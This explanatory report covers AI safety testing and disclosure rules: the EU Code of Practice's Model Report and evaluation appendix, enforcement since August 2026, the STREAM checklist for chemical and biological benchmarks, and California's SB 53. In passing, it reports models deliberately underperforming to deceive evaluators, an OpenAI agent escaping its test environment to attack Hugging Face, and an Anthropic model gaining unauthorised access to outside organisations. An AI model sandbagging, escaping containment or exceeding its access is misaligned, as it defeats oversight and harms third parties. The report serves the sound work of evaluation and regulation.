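| The developer needs longer, and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith | Interim report with the reasons for release and any wider developments, then the full report | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
| The developer deliberately changes a model on the market in a way that undermines its case for release | New risk assessment and updated report | Before it releases the change |
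| Other events undermine the case, such as a serious incident or better test methods | Updated report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| The model is among the developer's most capable | Updated report | At least every six months |

Developers must give the Office access to an update within five business days of approving it. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Each update includes a version number and a log of changes.

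### Appendix 3: how to run the tests

Measure 7.3 covers what developers report, and Appendix 3 covers the quality of the tests. Appendix 3 first requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test as run, with no flaws in the method. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that biology benchmarks may fall short of this standard. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

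A developer can show reproducibility without publishing anything. One example Samwald and colleagues give is securely releasing test data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office, which is a sensible way to handle a weapons benchmark.

#### Elicitation matched to likely misusers

Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation, and researchers later graded companies' published reports against it. Testers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise the risk that they draw out too little of the model's ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately scoring low. The appendix mentions fine-tuning the model and adjusting its computing effort, tools, prompts and surrounding software.

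The testers must also at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". For example, a criminal group that attacks company networks might use freely available software to run the model as an agent and try each target hundreds of times. Testing the model with one attempt per task and no tools would then fall short. If the developer sells fine-tuning, the testers should assume that the group would buy it. The testers must also match how ordinary customers are likely to use the model, so a company that plans to connect its model to laboratory software should test it with that software.

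The requirement to match the misuser is weak because the developer writes the scenario. If the scenario describes a lone amateur, matching the misuser is easy, and only the general "state-of-the-art" requirement demands more. The requirement on deception is difficult to satisfy because, as OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra suggest, a model can underperform undetected. A developer may therefore use every method known to work and still not be sure that a low score reflects the model's actual capability.

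Appendix 3.3 also requires developers to test their safeguards against people trying to defeat them, in proportion to how much the case for release depends on those safeguards.

#### Time, access and skills

Under Appendix 3.4, test teams need technical skill and knowledge of the relevant danger, for example through a doctorate or three years of work in the field. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power to repeat tests. A testing period of at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model ...". Teams must also have enough staff, time and computing power to find software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", as happens when refusals are marked as wrong answers.

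#### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as the developer's own. The external evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and protect sensitive information. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

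One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have been through the full assessment, with its Model Report in the AI Office's hands. The developer must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
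- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- Nothing else about it is known that could materially increase the risk.

This saves developers from repeating expensive work on a smaller or older design, but it relies heavily on lightweight benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 and the stronger Claude Mythos 5, for example, had similar scores on automated biology tests but very different results on the protein-design project. Mythos 5 would have been the reference model in that case, so no harm would follow. If the roles were reversed, similar benchmark scores could hide a real increase in ability, and the stronger model could be wrongly exempted unless the developer noticed the increase by other means.

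The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, particularly for CBRN testing. But a developer could also fail to appoint anyone because it offered a low fee or a short deadline, and the Code does not set minimum terms for the call.

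### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The AI Office gets the Model Report "without redactions", unless national security laws that bind the developer require them. A company that had tested its model on classified nuclear questions could presumably withhold those questions. A developer may not redact the report to protect trade secrets or hide hazardous details, but it may send the report through a secure channel, and EU law requires the Office to keep it confidential.

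Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or security, or that is commercially sensitive. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

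| Material | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Full text, within five business days of approval | Summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | Full text, by release in most cases | Summary, where necessary |
| Scoring, elicitation and baselines | In the Model Report | No specific requirement |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request | No requirement |
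| Detailed records of evaluations | On request, for at least ten years after release | No requirement |
| Outside evaluators' reports | With the Model Report, where confidentiality allows | If the evaluators publish them |

The minimum for public disclosure is well below what the best developers already publish. A company could cut a document as long as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 to a few pages of general description and still fairly claim to follow Measure 10.2. The chapter also has no mechanism for the AI Office to tell the public that it has read a Model Report and found the testing adequate.

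Outside researchers can also make information public. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. Because this work happens after release, it cannot inform the decision to release the model.

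### What the Code leaves to the developer

For anyone comparing results, the biggest gap is that Measure 7.3 doesn't require a confidence interval, the number of questions or the number of runs. Sample sizes, statistical significance and statistical power appear only in the glossary, as examples of how a developer "may" show internal validity. A regulator who received only a score of 62% could argue that the test lacked rigour, but not that the report omitted a required statistic.

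The chapter has no form for the Model Report either, although the Transparency chapter has a standard Model Documentation Form. Developers may organise a Model Report as they like, so two companies could both satisfy Measure 7.3 but describe their elicitation in ways that can't be compared, one in hours of staff time and the other as a list of techniques.

Developers also choose their benchmarks, their risk tiers and the scenarios that determine how hard they test. They decide when a human baseline is "applicable" and, at least initially, when a public summary is "necessary". They do not have to record, before a test, what score would change their conclusion.

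### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, fines for inadequate safety precautions can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

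The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and did not concern dangerous capabilities. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions on Article 55.

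Recent security failures made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described cover the same subjects as the August requests and may be the same ones, though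 Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says they followed the advice of an expert panel that met on 9 October.

The investigation has exposed a dispute about when the rules begin to apply. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On either view, a model used only internally can have dangerous abilities for months before its Model Report is due. Signatories still promise to assess risks throughout development and to report serious incidents. They must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

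The Commission does not appear to have issued a template for the Model Report, and no report filed under the Code appears to be public. Companies may well have filed some through a private channel. Recent guidance covers other parts of the chapter. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who in a company should be responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, is directly relevant to Appendix 3.5. It reports on a July workshop where the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, and some asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Office says its views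 may change.

The Office is also preparing to rely less on developers' accounts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission has since invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", a term that usually refers to evaluators working inside a company.

### Too much or too little?

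The most obvious objection to the Code is the workload, which is heavy for a developer that upgrades its models every month or two. A signatory must assess at least four risks with state-of-the-art methods, bring in outsiders, allow around four weeks for many of the evaluations, and update the report on its best models every six months. The exemption for similarly safe models, the option to reuse earlier assessments and the 15-day extension reduce this work, and the largest developers already do much of the testing.

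A stronger objection is that the standard is uncertain. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", so a developer that tests as well as its competitors has not necessarily done enough. The standard rises as research advances, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This weakens the legal certainty that the Commission offers as a reason to sign. Secrecy is also a concern because the unredacted reports will put several companies' descriptions of dangerous abilities, elicitation methods and security measures in one office, which will be an attractive target for spies.

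Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Act's enforcers rely on definitions that developers partly write themselves. Developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

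The criticism is only partly right about companies that have signed the Code. They must justify their risk tiers and release decisions, and must keep a record of "key decisions" that the AI Office can request. The Office can therefore see much of their reasoning on request, but the public can't, and companies that haven't signed have made none of these commitments. Even the Office would find it difficult to compare companies, because each describes its choices in its own terms. A standard template would help, and it wouldn't require changing the Code, since signatories have already agreed to read the Code together with any guidance the Office issues.

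## The STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests, August 2025

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. It focuses on what the public can read, whereas under the EU Code most of the detail about a test goes to the regulator, in whatever form the developer chooses. STREAM divides a full account of a chemical or biological benchmark into 28 criteria, each with a sample passage from an invented model report. It also includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. Use of the checklist is voluntary.

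### How the team wrote it

STREAM builds on the checklist Righetti had used on OpenAI's CBRN tests. Three lead authors separately expanded that checklist, adding shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports and the details they found most useful for interpreting a result. They then merged their drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The experts had worked on transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or misuse risks.

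To check consistency, five people scored two recent model reports with a near-final version of the checklist, and the team clarified the wording in response to their comments. McCaslin and colleagues don't report how closely the five agreed, although they ask developers to report agreement among their own graders.

The team had set four goals before it began drafting:

- **Only informative reporting should earn credit.** The team avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed. It asked instead about specifics, such as whether anyone independent had reviewed the answer key.
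- **Reporting should add little work.** The checklist should not demand much more effort than a rigorous test already takes. When the team wrote its own sample answers, a few sentences were often enough.
- **Developers should not have to publish secrets.** This covers security hazards and proprietary methods.
- **Different reviewers should mostly reach the same grade.** The criteria should leave little room for personal judgment.

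### Marks and the single-document rule

Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details. A report earns 1 point if it gives the whole minimum and all or most of the further details, and 0.5 for the minimum alone. It earns 0 if any part of the minimum is missing, whatever further details it gives. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications, and the method of recruitment is a further detail. A report that describes how the developer recruited virologists but omits how many took part scores 0.

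No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Six cover the marking of written answers, three for human markers and three for autograders, and don't apply to multiple-choice tests. Three others apply only if the developer has a human baseline, and two only if it doesn't. With a human baseline, a multiple-choice test therefore has 20 criteria to meet, and a written test marked by experts has 23.

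Reviewers mark each test separately, but mark the five criteria on interpretation once for the whole report. All criteria carry the same weight. McCaslin and colleagues consider that a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They kept the half mark because incomplete information can still be useful.

Only information in the model report counts toward STREAM. A developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper. OpenAI's o1 report would have lost credit because it lacked an expert score on ProtocolQA. The rule is meant to give readers the evidence in one place and to keep important facts from getting lost across documents. A developer can still refer readers to another document for more detail, as some of the sample passages do, provided the report includes the required facts.

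### Threat relevance

Three criteria connect a test to the danger it is supposed to measure. To meet the minimum for the threat model criterion, the developer must state the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI abilities that would help, with enough context for a reader to tell which threat each test addresses. For full credit, the developer must name the threat and ability for each test, explain why the test is a good measure, and acknowledge any major limitation. In the sample passage, the developer justifies a virology troubleshooting test by saying that its expert consultants consider troubleshooting a necessary step that takes very specific knowledge. It also acknowledges that the questions don't cover pathogens that anyone has used as weapons.

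#### Score ranges

To meet the next criterion at a minimum, the report must say whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, or else say that the test plays no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, the reason for choosing them, and when the developer set them.

In the sample, the developer registered a rule-out threshold of 60% with an outside party before testing. A higher score would be only minor evidence of expert-level troubleshooting ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. The developer adds that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow group of techniques that most attackers would not need.

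McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting ranges before the test, but a developer doesn't lose marks for setting them afterwards if it says so, because the checklist grades only reporting. Disclosing the timing is still better than giving a threshold with no date, since readers can discount a threshold that the developer chose after seeing the score.

#### An example question

For half credit, the developer must publish at least one question and a sample answer. For full credit, it must also say whether the question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance, and explain any difference. It may redact sensitive parts if the rest still shows how complex the task is.

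The sample passage includes a redacted question that still gives readers enough detail to tell the test apart from a quiz on textbook facts. The question asks for a laboratory protocol for modifying a pathogen, and the developer has blacked out the pathogen and the trait to be changed. Readers can still see that the answer needs four separate components, that the hidden protocol steps are about 600 words long, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

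Developers may worry that a published question will end up in training data. Publishing one question carries a much lower risk than publishing a whole benchmark, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, in which three of the checklist's authors applied it to real reports in October 2025.

### Test construction and grading

This is the largest group, with nine criteria. The first three rows below apply to every test.

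| Subject | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | How many the model answered | If the developer used part of a longer test, the full length and how it chose the part |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, short answer and so on | Unusual scoring rules, and any departure from the designers' method |
| Answer key | Who designed the test, and the qualifications of any of the developer's staff who wrote or changed the key | Quality checks, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
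| Human markers | Their qualifications and employer | Their number, recruitment and any training |
| Human marking process | The instructions, and whether markers knew whose answers they were reading | How many people marked each answer, and how they settled differences |
| Human markers' agreement | Any statement about how well they agreed | A statistic, or a reason why none is suitable |
| Autograder | Which model it was | Any changes to that model |
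| Autograder's process | Its instructions and how it judged answers | An example prompt, whether it marked each answer more than once, and how the developer combined the marks |
| Check on the autograder | Whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or another autograder | The level of agreement, or the reason for not checking |

The sample passages on human marking describe five specialists with microbiology doctorates and two hours of training. Three of them marked each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagreed on 23% of questions, discussed each case for 15 minutes, and excluded the 7% of responses on which they still disagreed. Readers need the 7% figure because the excluded answers are probably the hardest to judge, and dropping them could raise or lower the score.

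The choice of agreement statistic matters because markers can often agree by chance. Suppose two markers each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90 of them. Two markers who passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics McCaslin and colleagues suggest, measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the markers closed. Here they closed 8 of 18 percentage points, which gives a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the sample, the developer reports 0.81 on a similar scale.

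To check its autograder, the sample developer had three experts mark a random 10% of the answers and found a correlation of about 0.8 between their marks and the autograder's. This would earn full credit, but a correlation shows only that both rank the answers in a similar order. An autograder that marked every answer ten points too low could correlate perfectly with the experts and still make the model look safer than it is. Reporting the average expert mark and the average autograder mark as well would show whether this had happened.

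### Elicitation

A report must state which tested versions were identical to the released model, and which had full or reduced safeguards. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's. OpenAI's report on o1-preview gave only a near-final version's score on the Gryphon test, so it would have needed such an estimate for that test.

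To meet STREAM's minimum standard on safeguards, a report must list those that were active and state whether the testers tried to bypass them or used a version of the model without them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard the testers tried and how much refusals affected the result. The number of refused questions is especially useful because it lets readers recalculate the score without those questions.

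The criterion on elicitation methods is the most detailed. At a minimum, the developer must briefly describe how it prompted the model, how many answers it drew and which one it counted, and whether the model had tools, supporting software (known as scaffolding) or extra training. Full credit requires much more:

- how the developer designed its prompts, with examples where possible
- which tools and scaffolding the model had
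- the limits on time or text length
- technical settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- the data or methods behind any extra training

In the sample passages, six researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation. They drew five answers to each question and counted the best, doubled the usual response length limit, and gave the model 120 seconds to answer instead of 30. For a test on modifying pathogens, they also gave the model scientific databases and told it to act as a senior researcher. They checked transcripts for failures caused by faulty software or unclear instructions before running the full test. Unlike a statement that the developer used "custom fine-tuning", this detail would let an outsider judge whether a determined attacker would be likely to get more out of the model.

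### Model performance

A report must give the most suitable summary of the scores, usually the mean, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum to be informative too. The mean describes typical behaviour, but one accurate answer to a dangerous question can be enough to do harm. To earn full credit, the report must give the figures in text, a table or a labelled graph. A chart with unlabelled bars earns only half credit.

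The report must also give a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and, for full credit, the number of times the developer ran the whole test. The Code of Practice requires neither. The developer may choose the measure, and two common choices measure different kinds of uncertainty. If a model gives the same 31 right answers out of 50 in all ten runs, an interval based on variation between runs would have no width, while one based on the number of questions would run from roughly 48% to 74%. Either could earn the credit, so two developers' intervals may not be comparable.

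The last criterion in this group covers results under other conditions, such as with different tools or safeguards. At a minimum, the developer must report these results or say that it ran no such tests. For full credit, the detailed rubric also requires the developer to confirm whether it reported the highest score it obtained under any condition, and to say whether it checked the training data for the test's questions. Confirming the highest score guards against selective reporting, because a developer hiding a higher score would have to make a false statement instead of just leaving the score out.

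The sample results show how far conditions can move a score:

| Testing conditions | Mean score (95% interval) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, mean of five runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding, mean of five runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

### Baselines

If there is a human baseline, STREAM's minimum is to report the number of participants, their qualifications, their average score or an equivalent, the time they were allowed, and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires reporting how the developer recruited them, what incentives they had, how long they spent, the uncertainty in their score, and any differences between their test and the model's.

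The sample describes 15 experts with doctorates in relevant sciences, who had up to eight hours and could use the internet but not AI tools. They earned $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. In a survey afterwards, 14 of the 15 rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or more. These details matter because poorly motivated experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The experts averaged 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the sample passages describe the same test, the model was almost 15 points below the experts under standard conditions but slightly above them in the most thorough set-up. The second comparison favours the model because it had five attempts at each question and the experts had one, although an attacker can also ask five times. A developer that reported only the standard result could truthfully describe the model as well below expert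 level.

A developer without a human baseline must explain why a comparison with people would be impractical or uninformative, and provide another reference point. For full credit, the developer must support the explanation with evidence, justify the reference point, and acknowledge its main uncertainties. In one sample, the developer cites export controls that would have made recruitment slow and legally risky. In another, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds of discussion that scores of 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and scores above 65% are highly concerning.

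Earlier models' scores can also serve as the reference point, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is only slightly better than the one before, every report can be reassuring while the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

### Interpretation

The last five criteria deal with how the developer got from its results to a decision.

| Subject | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
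|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model's ability or risk level, and how this affected decisions | How much each test contributed, and any other important evidence |
| Falsification | What results would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |
| Forecast | How performance might improve over three to six months, and what this means for risk | The reasoning, and when the next threshold might be reached |
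| Time for interpretation | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether any notable disagreement or uncertainty arose | What it was and how the developer dealt with it |

The criterion on forecasts is stricter for open-weight models. Their developers must also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead, because outsiders can keep improving a model once they have its weights.

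#### What would have changed the verdict

The falsification criterion applies to the overall verdict, while the earlier criterion on score ranges applies to a single test. A report could give a threshold for each of ten tests but not how many of them the model would have to cross before the developer raised its risk rating.

In the sample passage, the developer would have raised its rating if at least three of these five conditions held:

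- The model beat the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices with the model did at least 30 percentage points better than those without it.
- Red-teamers got past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests showed a major increase in the threat under four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thought the model needed stronger safeguards.

The developer shared these conditions with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart before testing.

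Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together and would find a rule like this artificial. The October follow-up accepts that such judgments can be justified and are harder to register in advance. It asks for an indicative list of results that would signal substantially higher risk than expected. Developers can revise the list when they learn something new, and it is still useful because readers can compare the two versions and ask what changed.

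#### Time and dissent

McCaslin and colleagues included the time allowed for interpreting results because safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days before a release. In the sample, testing ended by 23 December, the team considered the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model came out on 25 January. STREAM sets no minimum, so a developer that gave its team one afternoon would earn full credit for reporting that, though it would have to defend the decision in public.

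A developer gets no credit for reporting on disagreement if it says nothing about it. If everyone agreed, it must say so, and for full credit it must also explain how it would have handled a dispute. In the sample, three of eight safety team members objected to a "medium" risk rating. One found some observations from the uplift study more worrying than its numbers, one doubted that red-teamers had matched a well-resourced attacker, and one expected the model to improve faster than forecast. An outside panel voted two to one for the medium rating. The company kept the rating but decided to retest the model sooner and monitor its use more closely.

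This is probably the hardest criterion to satisfy honestly, because published dissent could embarrass a company or be used against it in court, and staff may be less willing to object if they expect to read about it in the model report. The checklist allows developers to leave out sensitive information here but does not address those pressures.

### Withheld details and attestations

A developer can still get credit for a detail that is too sensitive to publish if its model report states that it gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party then provides an attestation. The developer decides what is sensitive, and the rule covers proprietary methods as well as hazards. STREAM draws on the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for what to withhold, but the Forum did not ask for outside confirmation.

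A developer can redact parts of an example question or an autograder's prompt without an attestation and still earn the credit, as long as enough of the text remains.

McCaslin and colleagues' general rule requires only that an attestation be "relevant to this information". They don't set a form or minimum length, or say whether the independent party has to judge the material or merely confirm receiving it. They are more specific about cases where a developer can't show that its elicitation was rigorous without revealing secrets. The attestation should then vouch for the rigour and appear in the model report. For methods of defeating safeguards, a footnote allows the developer to omit the details if it has shared them with at least one third party, and doesn't mention an attestation.

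The gap matters because attestations can vary greatly in value. One institute might write, "We received the developer's account of its elicitation methods," which confirms only that a document exists. Another might write that it had read the account, that the testers had tried fine-tuning, tools and repeated attempts, and that it doubted a skilled attacker would do much better. Under the general rule, both could earn the credit.

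*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* brings the rule closer to the second version. It suggests that the third party check and publicly state whether elicitation followed best practice. In its own grading, it gave credit wherever a report cited sensitivity as its reason for an omission and provided third-party attestations.

The sample passage on the overall conclusion comes closest to a model attestation. In it, a fictional developer withholds the details of 12 internal threat tests and reports that six US government biosecurity experts confirmed its risk rating after seeing the results. But the confirmation appears only in the developer's words, and the passage omits how long the experts had and whether anyone paid them. The headings that Staufer and colleagues proposed for audit cards would fill most of these gaps.

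Filing a Model Report with the EU's AI Office would satisfy only the first step, because the Code gives the Office no mechanism for a public attestation.

### Limits and objections

STREAM covers only benchmarks, partly because there was no time to cover other kinds of test. Some of its criteria would suit red teaming and uplift studies, but they would not be sufficient for reporting either. This is a serious limitation, as the paper's own sample shows. The fictional developer bases its conclusion mainly on an uplift study, then on red teaming, and describes its two benchmarks as "supporting" and "minor" evidence. The checklist would therefore assess the reporting of those benchmarks in detail but hardly assess the reporting of the tests that matter most to the conclusion.

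STREAM grades only reporting, so full marks don't prove that a model is safe, and a developer can earn full credit on several criteria by admitting a weakness, for example that it had no time to check its autograder. This is reasonable, because readers who know about a weakness can allow for it. The danger is that a company could advertise a high mark as a safety rating.

Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and outsiders may not know when they do. For example, a developer must disclose if all its experts came from one research group. If it doesn't, a reviewer is unlikely to find out and will probably award the point. STREAM acknowledges this problem but offers no remedy, so these items depend on the developer's honesty.

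Developers may also object to the workload. A report on ten written tests, each with expert markers and a human baseline, would need up to 185 entries: 18 for each test and five for the whole report. STREAM responds that many entries take a sentence or two, that a developer can describe its threat models and standard elicitation once, and that outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. This is convincing for facts a developer already has, such as the number of questions, but less so for agreement statistics or a well-paid expert baseline, which cost money. A developer can avoid some of those costs by explaining why it did not do the work.

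*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* says that some subjective judgment was unavoidable when three of the authors graded real reports, although the checklist was meant to leave little room for it. Two of them usually graded each test independently, and the three then settled differences by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Small gaps between two companies' grades are therefore weak evidence that one reports better than the other.

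### Uplift studies, cyber tests and later versions

There appears to be no public second version of STREAM, and no public edition for cyber tests or uplift studies. The first version was still the latest when its authors graded real reports in October 2025, and they recommended that others extend the approach to more risks and methods.

For uplift studies, the first version has an appendix of provisional advice based on interviews with people who had run them. It carries no marks. The advice covers four subjects:

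- **The task.** Evaluators should explain how they chose and designed the task and whether they consulted experts. They should also state its limits, such as a short time span or a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen.
- **The participants.** A report should say how the evaluators defined "novice", how they recruited people, and what the study was too small to show. An AI company's own staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers.
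- **The comparison group.** People without the model may still meet AI in search results, use a chatbot at home or get help from someone in the other group. Evaluators should report what they did to prevent this and any notable cases.
- **Use of the model.** Evaluators should state which models participants had, whether safeguards were on, and what training and tools they received. Several interviewees had seen participants make less use of the models than expected.

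The advice on sample size would apply to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which was too small to rule out a modest effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published by a different group in May 2026, gives fuller guidance for these trials. It says that STREAM excludes them, which is true of STREAM's graded criteria but not of its appendix. The new guidance has 33 guidelines under five principles, which concern whether a trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can see and repeat the work. It covers trial design as well as reporting, and applies to AI in any field.

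Two of the checklist's recommendations would change how developers run trials. The first is to keep the same version of the model throughout a study, so that all participants use the same product. The second is to use a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This means that, if the AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur in fewer than 5 of 1,000 trials, compared with 50 under the usual threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold requires roughly 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect, which would be a heavy burden for a trial that lasts weeks in a laboratory.

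STREAM already covers part of what a cyber edition would need. In many cyber tests, the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer instead of answering questions. For such tests, McCaslin and colleagues already ask for the number of subtasks, the criteria for success, the scaffolding and tools, and a description of the environment the model worked in. A cyber edition would need new threat models and example tasks. It would also need a different approach to baselines, since the time a skilled person takes to break into a system may be more informative than a percentage score.

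## US state laws on published test results, from September 2025

STREAM is voluntary, but since September 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish some information about how they tested their models for catastrophic risk. The three laws share most of their wording. They require summaries but almost none of the detail about method that STREAM lists.

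### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill was written to carry out the recommendations of a working group on the most advanced AI models, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

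The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish anything about risk assessments, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue could train and release a model of that size without mentioning dangerous capability tests.

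#### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic contents are administrative, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its own published framework
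- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- any other steps it took to follow the framework

A system card or model card that includes this information counts as the transparency report. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports individual test scores and expert comparisons, which is far more than the law requires. A large developer could probably comply with one paragraph saying that it assessed chemical, biological and cyber risks under its framework, found the model below every threshold, had one outside firm test it, and obtained its safety committee's approval. The law does not require a score, the number of questions, the version tested, the state of the safeguards, the elicitation method or a human baseline. The developer does not have to name its outside evaluators or describe their access, and if it used none, it could comply by saying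 so.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a developer has to summarise. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Tests of how much a model helps a human hacker who directs every step therefore arguably fall outside the definition, though such help is among the most common cyber concerns. The list also omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU Code.

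The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A developer relying on this exclusion would need to compare what its model provides with what a web search turns up, as an uplift study does, but would not have to publish the comparison.

#### Thresholds and internal use

In a separate public framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses third parties. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

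This gives the public some protection against developers changing thresholds after the results come in. Californians can compare the old and new versions themselves, whereas under the EU Code the public gets a summary at most. The 30-day window weakens the protection, because a developer could raise a threshold on the day it releases a model and explain the change a month later.

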